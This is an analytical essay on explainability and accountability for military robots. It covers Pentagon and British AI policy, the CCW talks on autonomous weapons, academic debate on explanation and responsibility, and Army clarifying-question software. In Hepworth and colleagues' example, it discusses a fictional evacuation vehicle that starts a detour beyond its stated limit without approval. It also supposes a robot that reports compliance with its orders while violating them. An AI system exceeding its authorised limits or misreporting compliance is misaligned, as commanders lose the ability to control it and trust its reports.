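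Several of its requirements bear on explanation. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. This last requirement, like the clarifying questions of the Army laboratory's robot, gives little protection when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong conclusion.

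The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Because the personnel give the explanation, an engineer who can show from test data why a classifier confuses tractors with armoured vehicles may satisfy this requirement even if the robot displays only a label. If learning changes how the system operates, the army must test it again, which would discourage a unit from letting an armed robot learn during a mission.

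The directive does not cover the casualty robot, because it excludes unarmed platforms. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which cover both combat and non-combat uses, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI's development and use. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel adequately understand the technology and how it works, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and documentation. "Governable" includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system.

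For the casualty robot, traceability in this sense would cover the images used to train it to recognize unoccupied buildings and the tests of that ability. It does not clearly require the robot to store the camera image from the farm gate, which an investigator would probably want most. An army could therefore document a model's development thoroughly and still be unable to reconstruct one of its decisions.

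Both texts are departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change them without new legislation, although Congress has required it to report changes to the directive. Recent memoranda have emphasised speed. One from July 2025 let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones themselves. In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that sought AI models without supplier restrictions on lawful military use. It also provided for a body that could waive requirements not imposed by statute. Those include the directive and the principles, so the protection they offer depends partly on how the department uses that power. The Geneva Conventions remain binding under both memoranda.

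### A British comparison

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, so its forces have treaty duties that American forces do not. The Ministry of Defence published the main part of its AI rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The rulebook applies to AI across defence, including unarmed robots, and puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022.

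One of the principles, understanding, requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. This is closer to a demand for explainability than the American principle of traceability, because it covers outputs as well as technology and methods. If the squad leader's tablet shows a route through the yard, the leader should have some way to understand why the system chose it. But "appropriately" allows much less than a full explanation, and the word "unoccupied" beside the route might be enough for a Soldier under fire.

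Another principle requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and their effects. Under JSP 936, defence organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI, so an inquiry has at least one person to question about how the organisation introduced a robot. This helps accountability even if the robot provides no explanation, but an officer who cannot find out why the robot acted as it did may have little to tell the inquiry.

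### Which systems the Geneva talks covered

States have tried for more than a decade to agree on common rules for autonomous weapons. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States and Russia. A Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days over three years drafting elements of a possible agreement, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

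The talks concern lethal weapons but may also cover unarmed robots. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it.

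The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. EJIL: Talk! casts doubt on this, because in a network different sensors may supply the target on different days. A sensor could count as part of a weapon system merely because it can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review it under Article 36.

The US Army plans to use scouts that are meant to pass target data to loitering munitions. Together, a scout and munition would clearly be an autonomous weapon under this description if the munition could attack without further human action. Treating them as one system seems sensible because the munition may destroy whatever the scout mislabels. If an operator has to approve each strike, the combination does not fit the description, even if the operator relies entirely on the scout's label. The casualty robot does not fit it either, unless someone connects its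 sensors to a weapon.

### How explainability entered and left the draft

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's December draft, does not mention explainability, traceability or predictability by name, but it would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States are also to provide understandable interfaces, train people in the weapon's limits and maintain effective ways to investigate incidents. Another measure would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters by itself, including through learning during the mission.

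By July 2026 the draft went further, with a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC urged states to keep the paragraph, arguing that, together with the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, it put into practice the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks.

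Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the adopted report contains none of the four terms, that the final text lost its references to ethical considerations and to design and development, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it is not a neutral source. Austria, which also wants a treaty, gave a similar account at the preparatory meeting, where its delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations.

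Some of the substance survived, since the chair told the same meeting that the measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Understanding a weapon's effects is different from understanding its decisions. A commander can foresee that an anti-tank mine will explode under a heavy vehicle without any explanation of why it does so. Conversely, a robot might explain every choice clearly and still be unpredictable. Foresight is more important for the duties before an attack. But after a wrongful death, an investigator who knows only that the weapon was usually predictable still does not know why it killed this person.

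Commercial and military secrecy may be one reason to resist a duty to explain. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that nobody should read the report as requiring anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. An inquiry into a misidentification might need this material. An army could still get access through its contracts with suppliers, but an outside investigator or a victim's family would have no such contract.

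Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I either, also insisted that the elements create no new obligations. In its view, control need not be constant and direct, and a weapon may perform functions such as navigation by itself within limits a person has authorised. A robot that loses its radio link could therefore continue its mission if somebody had approved this beforehand.

### What the states want

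Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. This may be true of some, but outsiders would find the claim hard to check without records or explanations.

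The United States also opposes new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. That month the American delegation reportedly objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which is close to the wording of the Pentagon's own policies. A person can exercise judgment when launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards, so the wording affects how much that person can reasonably be held responsible for.

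The Red Cross supports a treaty but thinks the drafted elements do too little. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering fighters. It would limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would rule out a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries troops but may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. With these limits, a machine would make fewer difficult judgements, so less would depend on its ability to explain them.

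Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons and wanted a draft protocol in 2027, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then suggested negotiating until 2028, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in a General Assembly committee. Midway through the November review conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

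The convention works by consensus, so these majorities could not decide the outcome. On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years to work on an instrument, and the group is to recommend its legal form in 2028. The conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty remained possible, Anews reported, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. States could restore explainability to the text during these two years, but any state that opposes it can block it again.

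### The kind of account each text requires

| Text | Does it bind the United States? | What people need | Does it cover unarmed robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Not as a treaty, though customary law overlaps with it | Foresight of likely harm and feasible checks | The duty of constant care does |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | No, but US policy requires legal reviews | Evidence of how a weapon will behave | Possibly, as part of a weapon system |
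| Rome Statute, Articles 28 and 30 | No | Proof of what the accused knew, intended or should have known | Yes, if somebody uses one in a crime |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | As Pentagon policy | An understandable interface, and staff who can audit and explain the technology | No |
| AI ethical principles (2020) | As Pentagon policy | Documentation and trained staff who understand the system | Yes |
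| JSP 936 (2024) | No, it is British policy | Means of understanding the system and its outputs | Yes |
| Geneva elements (September 2026) | No | Understanding of the weapon's use and anticipated effects | Only as part of a weapon system |

None of these texts expressly requires a robot to give its own reasons for a decision. JSP 936 comes closest, because it requires designers to help people understand what a system produces. The American principle of traceability calls for records most clearly, and the duty to investigate in the December draft does so less directly. Courts also need records, but the Rome Statute does not require armies to build robots that keep them. The rules on attacks mainly require people to foresee what a weapon will do and check what they can.

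The casualty robot could comply with these rules while explaining little. If an American squad used it, the Pentagon's directive would not apply, and the ethical principles would require documentation and adequate understanding. The robot could meet both requirements without telling the squad leader that it had mistaken the farm for an empty compound. Gervits's claim that explainability is critical in tactical environments therefore goes beyond what the law requires, and its supporters must defend it on moral or practical grounds.

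## Arguments over whether explanation provides accountability

A moral defence of Gervits's claim has to connect what a robot reports about its decisions with whether anybody answers for the results. Gervits did not set out this connection, but a supporter could do so in four steps:

1. To hold someone accountable for a harm, people need to know why it occurred.
2. If a robot chose the action that caused the harm, its reasons for the choice are part of why the harm occurred.
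3. An explainable robot can supply those reasons.
4. Explainability therefore supports accountability.

A robot's "reasons" here need only be the information, goals and rules that led it to choose one action over another. The argument does not depend on the robot having a mind.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defends the opening premise by comparing AI systems with people. We need to know why a person acted before we can decide how culpable they are, and we must likewise trace an AI system's reasoning to find the fault and assign responsibility. This seems right for the casualty robot in the invented case. If it drove through the farmyard because its map showed no farm, investigators would ask who supplied the map and who checked that the robot had interpreted the order correctly. If it had recognised the farm and entered anyway, they would turn to the people who decided how much weight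 it should give to orders.

The conclusion that explainability supports accountability is modest and fairly convincing. *Towards Responsible AI* goes further and claims that building explainability into AI systems can "ensure accountability", which the premises do not show. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adopts a definition from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He considers people accountable if they owe a forum, such as a court or an inquiry, an account and a defence of what they did, and the forum may question them and judge their conduct. On this definition, the robot's explanation is only one part of accountability. The robot might give a flawless account of why it entered the yard even though no officer has a duty to answer for its actions and no inquiry has the power to ask questions about them.

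Accountability doesn't always require an explanation either. An army can discipline an officer for sending out an untested robot, or compensate the family, without learning why the robot selected the yard. The opening premise is therefore also a little too strong, though it holds whenever blame depends on what went wrong.

In computer science, Dignum's *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) treats accountability, responsibility and transparency as separate requirements. Transparency in her sense lets people inspect the algorithms and data. Responsibility requires a clear chain from the system's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer. Somebody has to establish that chain no matter how open the software is.

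### Standards for robots that explain themselves

The argument is stronger if the explanations have to meet a demanding standard. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) proposed one for unarmed robots that share spaces with the public. Under this standard, a robot should be able to explain what caused its action, what purpose the action served and which norms the robot took into account, while the explanation is still useful. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz work at Tufts University, which partnered with the Army laboratory on the research behind Gervits's claim.

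The causal part matters most when something goes wrong. A robot that drops an object may have lost its grip, or it may have let go because it wrongly registered a user's command to do so. Anyone who wants to correct the robot, or to decide who was at fault, needs to know which happened. The stated cause must also be the real one. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a philosopher's example. You can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. Similarly, a program might predict a robot's choices from its inputs without showing how the robot made them.

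Knowing a robot's purposes and norms helps people interpret its behavior. If a robot with a low battery stands still because a child is blocking its charging station, an observer who is not told about the child will think the robot has failed to recharge. Stating the robot's purpose also helps people anticipate what it will do next, including in situations they have not seen.

An incident near Los Angeles shows why explanations need to be timely. A robot was patrolling a public boardwalk and advising people not to litter when a fight broke out. A bystander pressed the robot's buttons to summon the police, but the buttons did not call them, and the robot continued its patrol. A thorough audit of its software would not have helped at that moment, but one sentence saying that the robot could not call the police might have prompted the bystander to phone them instead.

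By this standard, the casualty robot might report at the gate that it is crossing the compound because this is the shortest way to the collection point, that it has classified the compound as unoccupied, and that it has an order to avoid a farm but no farm on its map. The squad leader could spot the mistake from the last clause alone. The case for explanation is strongest here because the report gives a person both the knowledge and the opportunity to prevent the harm. If the harm happens anyway, an inquiry can start from the report.

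Arnold and colleagues built a simulated shopping robot that answers "why" questions by referring to its rules. They acknowledge that the simulation assumes the robot knows exactly how its surroundings work, can observe everything in them, and always gets the expected results from its actions. None of this holds for a robot in a contested village. The researchers also leave open how a robot should refer to its own lack of knowledge and how it should encourage people to correct its mistaken model of the world. The premise that an explainable robot can supply its reasons is therefore easiest to defend in settings unlike the tactical ones Gervits had in mind.

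Even a perfect explanation of a robot's decision would omit some of the events that led to it. For example, the explanation could include the fact that the robot's map contained no farm, but probably not that a patrol had seen smoke that morning and nobody had updated the map.

### Whether Soldiers need explanations at all

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives the most detailed critique of explanation in this field. Wood, a philosopher, mainly discusses weapons. He believes explanations are valuable to the engineers who design AI systems and find their faults, but much less valuable to the people who use those systems in combat.

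He first observes that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, flies towards the radio signals that a radar emits. Soldiers need to know when it will work and when it won't, but they can learn this in training without being able to explain how the missile operates. When weapons do contain AI, it is often simple enough to be transparent. The debate therefore matters only for opaque systems, which are too complex for people to follow or have learned in ways nobody can trace.

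If an opaque system operates without supervision, nobody reads its explanations during the mission. An explanation beforehand would not help much, since nobody knows from what angle, in what light or at what temperature the system will encounter each object. A list of everything that might affect its decisions would be too long to use, and a short list would leave out factors that turn out to matter.

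A supervisor could read explanations during the mission, but they might be misleading. Wood cites an image classifier that produced heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image relevant to the classifier's answer. For a photograph of a dog, the heatmap showing evidence for a Siberian husky looked remarkably similar to the one showing evidence for a transverse flute, so neither gave much indication of whether the answer was right. A fuller explanation might reveal the problem, but a Soldier in combat may have neither the time nor the technical training to work through it.

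Wood also worries that officers may treat explainability as a formality and assume that anyone with general training can operate any system that has it. The operators would then know too little about their particular machine to notice when an explanation was suspect.

Wood thinks Soldiers need long practice with one system so that they can predict its behaviour. He compares this with living with a dog. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his labrador, Buddy, including the kind that means there is food nearby. He could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic than usual, but the stranger would not know what is usual for Buddy.

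Wood's example of failed teamwork is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after the crew mistook the plane for a fighter. He argues that opaque technology did not cause the disaster, and that better communication among the people involved would have prevented it. The case is good evidence that explainable technology is not enough, but weaker evidence that explanations don't help operators, because Wood also quotes an account that partly blames a poor interface between the crew and the system. An interface that clearly displayed the evidence for and against the aircraft being hostile would have been a kind of explanation.

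Wood's critique weakens the numbered argument less than it might seem to. He asks what people need in order to use a machine responsibly, and he accepts that explanations help to establish afterwards why it went wrong. He has engineers in mind, but an investigator needs much the same information. His arguments are mainly against explanations given during the action, which are also the ones that could prevent the harm.

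If blame depends on what people could foresee, as Matthias and St Amant and colleagues hold, a Soldier who can predict a robot's behaviour can fairly be held accountable for sending it. Prediction, which Wood emphasises, may therefore matter more for accountability than explanation does. But prediction is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and Arnold and colleagues point out that successful prediction may not extend beyond a single task. Wood also does not consider systems that learn during deployment, as the Army laboratory's robots are meant to. Such learning can make both a Soldier's practice with a robot and the army's tests of it out of date.

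### The handler

In a later paper, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) develops the comparison with dogs into a "humans-as-handlers" approach for opaque systems. Wood argues that we should think of the Soldier as a handler, like one who works with a combat assault dog. This is because a user expects a tool to do what it is for, while a handler knows that a dog may misbehave and watches for signs of it.

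The handler's work starts while the system is still in training. The handler learns what data is used to train it, sees its mistakes and how engineers correct them, and tries to trick or break it. During a mission, the handler decides whether the system can safely act in the situation. An officer may order a strike, but the handler must stop it if using the system would break the law of war. Afterwards, the handler helps write the report, works with the technicians who look for faults, and has a say in any retraining.

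The handler is also responsible for what the system does, just as a dog's handler is responsible for deciding to take off the muzzle. Wood thinks this helps to close the responsibility gap, since everyone knows in advance who is accountable.

Explanation plays a small role in this model. Wood thinks explanations "may cut both ways": they could help a handler who already knows the system well to predict it better, but they might also create a false sense of security that dulls the handler's instincts. He concludes that only research on real teams can settle the question.

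Wood discusses several respects in which machines differ from dogs:

- One dog's mistake affects one place, but a fault in networked software can affect many machines at once.
- Dogs err out of fear or frenzy, whereas machines err because of bad data, programming faults or enemy interference, so a handler must watch for different signs.
- A dog's mistake often belongs to a particular moment, while a machine's may reveal a wider defect that needs urgent repair.
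- A dog can be sincere with its handler, and it is unclear how a machine could be.
- A handler should not become so attached to a machine that they risk their life for it.

He suggests that pairing the handler with the software, and loading that software into a vehicle before each mission, might reduce the last problem because the handler would keep the same partner if the vehicle were lost.

Unlike a dog, a robot may change its habits overnight after a software update, while looking the same. Armies also hope that each Soldier will supervise several robots, which leaves less time to get to know any of them. Handlers also get killed or wounded, and if the casualty robot's handler is the one on the stretcher, the medic has to send the robot off without knowing its habits. Wood would reply that an explanation is a poor substitute for familiarity. He may be right, but in this case the medic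 has only the explanation to rely on.

Assigning responsibility to the handler also doesn't show that the handler deserves blame. Someone who has trained carefully with a robot may still be unable to foresee what it does in an unfamiliar village. It is useful that the army can make the handler answer questions, but investigators can't easily test a gut feeling. If the handler sent the robot only because it seemed to be behaving normally, they will want a record of what the robot had detected.

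### Delegated authority and stated limits

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want armies to command robots much as officers direct people under mission command. In this approach, which many Western armies have adopted, a commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

They offer this as an alternative to meaningful human control, the requirement that people know enough about a system, and have enough influence over it, to answer for what it does. They interpret control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and argue that this suits war badly because it needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and loses much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. In their model, the commander remains accountable for the mission, and the robot acts within limits that the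 army has tested and the commander has stated.

In their fictional example, a ground vehicle must evacuate an unconscious soldier who needs surgery and cannot be reached by aircraft. The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a steep, well-hidden one that may exhaust its battery. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report if its risk of detection rises above a set level, and notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back before it leaves.

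Dust on the track soon makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, which is within its limit, and the vehicle sends a short message giving the reason. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends its recommendation, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle starts the detour without a reply. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves. The casualty reaches the hospital.

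Explanation is still important in this model. The commander chooses a route using the vehicle's account of the risks, and follows the mission through brief reports that include reasons. Hepworth and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", and they expect the vehicle's decisions to be observable and explainable. Some verification doesn't require reasons, since anyone can check from the log that 7 per cent is over the limit of 5, but the reasons matter for deciding whether it was right to exceed the limit.

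The commander's late approval looks more important than it is because the casualty survived. Had the casualty died on the detour before the message arrived, the commander would have had no chance to approve or refuse it. Hepworth and colleagues could answer that the commander is still accountable, having chosen to delegate. That is reasonable if the order covered the loss of the radio link, which was foreseeable. For example, the commander could have limited how long a detour the vehicle could take without permission, and would then have been accountable for that specific decision.

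A limit works only if the robot can tell when it has reached it. A vehicle can measure a delay of 5 per cent, but the casualty robot in the invented case was told to keep clear of a farm that its map did not show. It could have driven through the yard and reported that it had complied with every order. If the robot had read back its route before departure, including the walled compound, the squad leader might have noticed the error while there was still time to talk. Under delegated command, explanation is probably most useful before departure, because the recipient does not need a working radio link later.

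Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of an accountability gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to a robot's deployment. There is always someone to question, but everyone in such a chain may have acted reasonably, as in Simpson and Müller's example of the collapsed bridge.

### Shifting blame to the recipient

An explanation can also weaken accountability by shifting blame to the person who receives it. Suppose the casualty robot's message reaches the squad leader's tablet three seconds before the robot enters the yard. He is under fire and reads it a minute later. The log will contain the robot's plan and no objection from him, so he will appear to have approved the route. Attention then moves away from the people who designed a system that gave him so little time to respond.

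Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give good reasons for this concern, although they discuss human oversight in general. A supervisor may not understand the system well enough to intervene, be unable to follow every step, act too slowly, or defer to the machine out of habit. Dignum's earlier account of human control also required the person deciding to have enough information when she must intervene. A message that arrives too late, or that the squad leader cannot interpret, doesn't meet this condition.

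One reply is that the problem is a bad rule for assigning blame. Receiving a message should make someone responsible only if they had time to read it, could understand it, had the authority to stop the robot and had a better alternative. To help investigators apply this rule, the robot and tablet could store, along with the message's text, when it appeared, when somebody opened it, and the last moment at which an order to stop would have worked. With these times, an inquiry would clear the squad leader and investigate the designers instead.

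Withholding explanations would not be fairer overall, because commanders could also use their ignorance as an excuse. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that a commander may authorise an attack well before an autonomous system carries it out, and can then deny knowing what the system did. That denial is much harder to make if the commander received an explanation and had time to consider it.

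The army must also decide what the robot does if nobody answers. Neither stopping nor continuing is always safe, so someone has to choose the default before the mission and be accountable for that choice.

These replies are convincing in principle, but whether they hold in practice depends on who runs the inquiry. *Follow the Norm* lists organisational incentives against transparency among the obstacles to accountability. A headquarters that bought a badly designed robot has an incentive to blame the squad leader who did not object and investigate no further.

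### Good reasons for bad decisions

People may also accept a bad decision because it comes with a plausible explanation. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that the language of justification can rationalise a robot's behaviour even if the robot was not designed to follow the norms it cites.

To address the problem of invented reasons, Arnold and colleagues propose generating the explanation from the same rules that the robot used to choose its action. A robot with no rule about protecting patients could not then cite one. This works to the extent that the explanation accurately reflects how the robot made its choice, which engineers would need to test. Arnold and colleagues also say that explanations which refer to norms should describe why an action occurred, not absolve the robot or make it responsible.

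A robot's explanation can be accurate without justifying its action. The robot may correctly report that it put the patient's survival above the risk to the family because its programmers designed it to, but that priority may still be wrong. Bovens's definition requires the forum to judge the conduct as well as hear the account of it. For that, the forum needs a standard that does not come from the robot, such as the commander's order, the law or the limits that the army set during testing.

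The way a robot speaks can make such judgement harder. *Follow the Norm* observes that people increasingly treat human-like AI systems as though they were accountable persons. A robot that apologises and gives its reasons may seem to have answered for the harm, though it has lost nothing and cannot be punished. Arnold and colleagues think a robot's claim that it was only trying to help is manipulative if no norm of helping guided its behaviour.

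Technical explanations carry a similar risk. An army might tell the family that the robot entered their yard because it had classified the compound as unoccupied. This would be true, and it might convince a busy official that the case was closed, but the family would still not know who decided that 70 per cent confidence was enough to send the robot through their home.

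## How robots have been built to ask questions and justify decisions

Gervits based the claim about explainability on two pieces of software: a program that chooses which clarifying question a robot should ask, and a robot architecture from Tufts University. In 2019, researchers at Tufts published a method for justifying a robot's actions by its rules. Both methods are for unarmed robots. Their inventors tested them with civilian participants, in simulations or on written dialogues.

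### The questions people ask

Gervits, Roque and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?*, studied what a robot should ask by putting people in the robot's place. They recruited 22 civilians online, and each steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft to put six tools into the right lockers, cabinets and crates. Twelve other tools were distractors. All the tools had invented names, such as "sonic optimizer", so participants could not tell from the name alone what to look for. They could type questions to a "commander", a researcher whose answers followed a fixed policy and revealed little.

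The dialogues form the HuRDL (Human-Robot Dialogue Learning) corpus, which contains 13 hours of interaction and 760 questions. About half of what the participants typed was open questions with words such as "what" or "where", and only 15 per cent was yes/no questions. Participants asked about colour more than any other feature, although only half the tool types varied by colour.

Some questions wasted time. Among the ten people whose commander gave them instructions, those who asked more often where things were tended to do worse. This is probably because the commander did not know where the tools were, though ten people are too few to be sure. Soldiers may also be unable to say where things are. The squad leader in the invented case knows about the farm only because a patrol saw smoke there, and may be unable to point to it on the robot's map. A robot therefore needs some idea of which questions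 its human partner can answer, as well as what information it lacks.

Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, analysed the same dialogues and found that people needed an average of 1.72 questions to resolve an ambiguity. The researchers had expected about three, because tools of the same type differed in three features. High-level orders, which named only the tool and its destination, took people about 40 per cent longer than orders broken into small steps, and questions made up more of the dialogue. Armies want to delegate in this way, but a robot given less detailed orders has to find out more.

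The participants were efficient, but they placed only 77 per cent of the tools correctly. Their questions are a useful record of what people do but may not be the best model for a robot. The participants were also not under fire, and the researchers left the effects of time pressure and workload for later study.

### How the software chooses a question

Gervits and colleagues then wrote software that chooses questions using a decision network, a diagram of linked variables from which a computer can calculate the best action. Some variables represent things that may be uncertain: which order the robot received, how many objects could fit the order, and what information the robot has about each object's colour, shape, size and other properties. Another part lists the twelve kinds of question people used most. The last part gives each question a value, or utility, which depends on the information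 the robot already has.

The expected utility of a question *a*, given the evidence *e*, is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *e*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over every state *s* that the robot thinks possible. The robot asks the question with the highest expected utility, uses the answer to rule out objects, and repeats this until one object remains.

The researchers tried two ways of setting the utilities. One copies people, so a question scores highly if participants asked it often. The other uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The utility of an open question about a property is the entropy of its possible values:

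U = −Σ P(value) × log₂ P(value)

Suppose a medic tells a robot to fetch "the trauma pack", a name it has never heard. Eight cases are in view and each is equally likely to be the right one. Four are green, two are black, one is white and one is red. Choosing among eight equally likely cases involves 3 bits of uncertainty. The robot could ask what colour the pack is, which has a utility of

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

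On average, the answer removes 1.75 of the 3 bits. If the medic says "green", four cases remain, and if she says "white", the search is over.

The robot could instead ask, "Is it the red one?" This is true of one case in eight, so the question yields

−(⅛ × log₂ ⅛ + ⅞ × log₂ ⅞) = 0.54 bits

The medic says no seven times out of eight, which leaves seven cases. The software gives yes/no questions a single score, averaged over all the colours the robot might name and weighted by their probability, which is 0.84 bits here. Even the best yes/no question, "Is it green?", yields only 1 bit, so the robot asks for the colour.

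Before it builds the network, the software also removes useless questions. It compares every pair of objects, lists the properties in which they differ, and looks for the smallest set of properties that distinguishes every pair. For example, if all eight cases are the same shape, the robot does not ask about shape.

The calculation treats every answer as equally easy to give and understand. In the dark, the medic may not know the colour. She could describe the pack in reply to "What does it look like?", but the robot might not understand her description. In the Army Research Laboratory's September 2021 announcement, Gervits suggested prioritising questions with simple answers, such as "What shape is it?", while admitting that these are not always good questions.

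This software can fairly be called explainable. An engineer who wants to know why the robot asked about colour can look up the eight candidates, the unknown property and the figures of 1.75 and 0.84. The explanation has high fidelity because these numbers produced the question. But it covers only the question, so if the robot then drops the pack or takes it to the wrong person, an engineer cannot use the network to find out why.

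### What the test measured

Gervits and colleagues compared their software with a simpler "slot-filling" program, which treats an object's unknown properties like blank fields on a form and chooses at random which to ask about next. Each program had to identify 2,000 objects in each of three settings: the spacecraft, a randomly generated world whose objects differed in three properties, and another whose objects differed in seven. The table gives the mean number of questions per order.

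| Setting | People | Slot-filling program | Network, utilities copied from people | Network, utilities from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 1.72 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Random world, three properties vary | not tested | 5.09 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Random world, seven properties vary | not tested | 2.66 | 1.96 | 1.85 |

The network was clearly more efficient, particularly where few properties varied and random questions were mostly useless. It is less clear how much the entropy calculation contributed. Gervits and colleagues had expected the utilities copied from people to fail in the random worlds, because those utilities came from the spacecraft, but the copied utilities did almost as well as the entropy version. The researchers think this is because the software had already removed the useless properties. A slot-filling program given the same shortened list would have been a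 stronger baseline.

All the programs identified the right object every time, because a simulated partner answered every question truthfully and the robot perceived every object correctly. The test therefore measured only how quickly the robot reached the right answer. Gervits and colleagues see no reason why the method would not work on physical robots, but acknowledge that such robots would have noisier sensors and might fail at the task.

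The method might have helped the casualty robot, whose map showed no farm. If its software had to match every name in an order to something on the map, the robot would have found no match for the farm and asked about it before leaving, for example what shape it was. The answer "a walled compound" would probably have been enough. But other software might treat an order to avoid something that isn't on the map as already obeyed. The robot would also ask nothing if it matched a name to the wrong thing on the map.

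The study counted a robot's questions but did not examine whether they helped anyone explain an accident or find the person accountable for it.

### The architecture around the questions

The Army laboratory put the question software into DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition), the Tufts architecture that links separate programs for hearing, seeing, remembering, planning and speaking. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes how DIARC processes an order. One component turns speech into text, and others work out what the speaker means, using what the robot sees and remembers. To reply, the robot runs much the same steps in reverse.

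DIARC can support explanation because it stores the robot's beliefs and its knowledge of actions explicitly, in a form that software can search and put into words. *Can you do this?* (2020) added probabilities to the robot's descriptions of its actions, so that people could question it about its own performance before, during and after a mission. Before strapping anyone to the casualty robot, a medic could ask how likely it was to get across a ditch. The answer would be only as good as the probabilities, and an estimate based on practice in dry ditches might be far too high for a muddy one.

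Earlier versions of DIARC responded to an ambiguous order by asking about every possible meaning. This can be a moral problem as well as a nuisance, because if a robot asks whether to block the road to the depot or the road to the hospital, the listener may conclude that it would be willing to do either. The 2020 work on clarification requests made the robot take moral considerations into account when generating these questions.

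The Army ran a separate project on robot dialogue from 2016 to 2021. *Bot Language* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2023) describes four experiments in which 93 people directed a distant, unarmed robot through a building. To imitate a contested radio network, the researchers gave participants no live video, only a map and still photographs that the robot sent on request. In the first three experiments, two hidden researchers controlled the robot, one handling the conversation and the other driving. In the fourth, software handled the conversation, but a person still drove.

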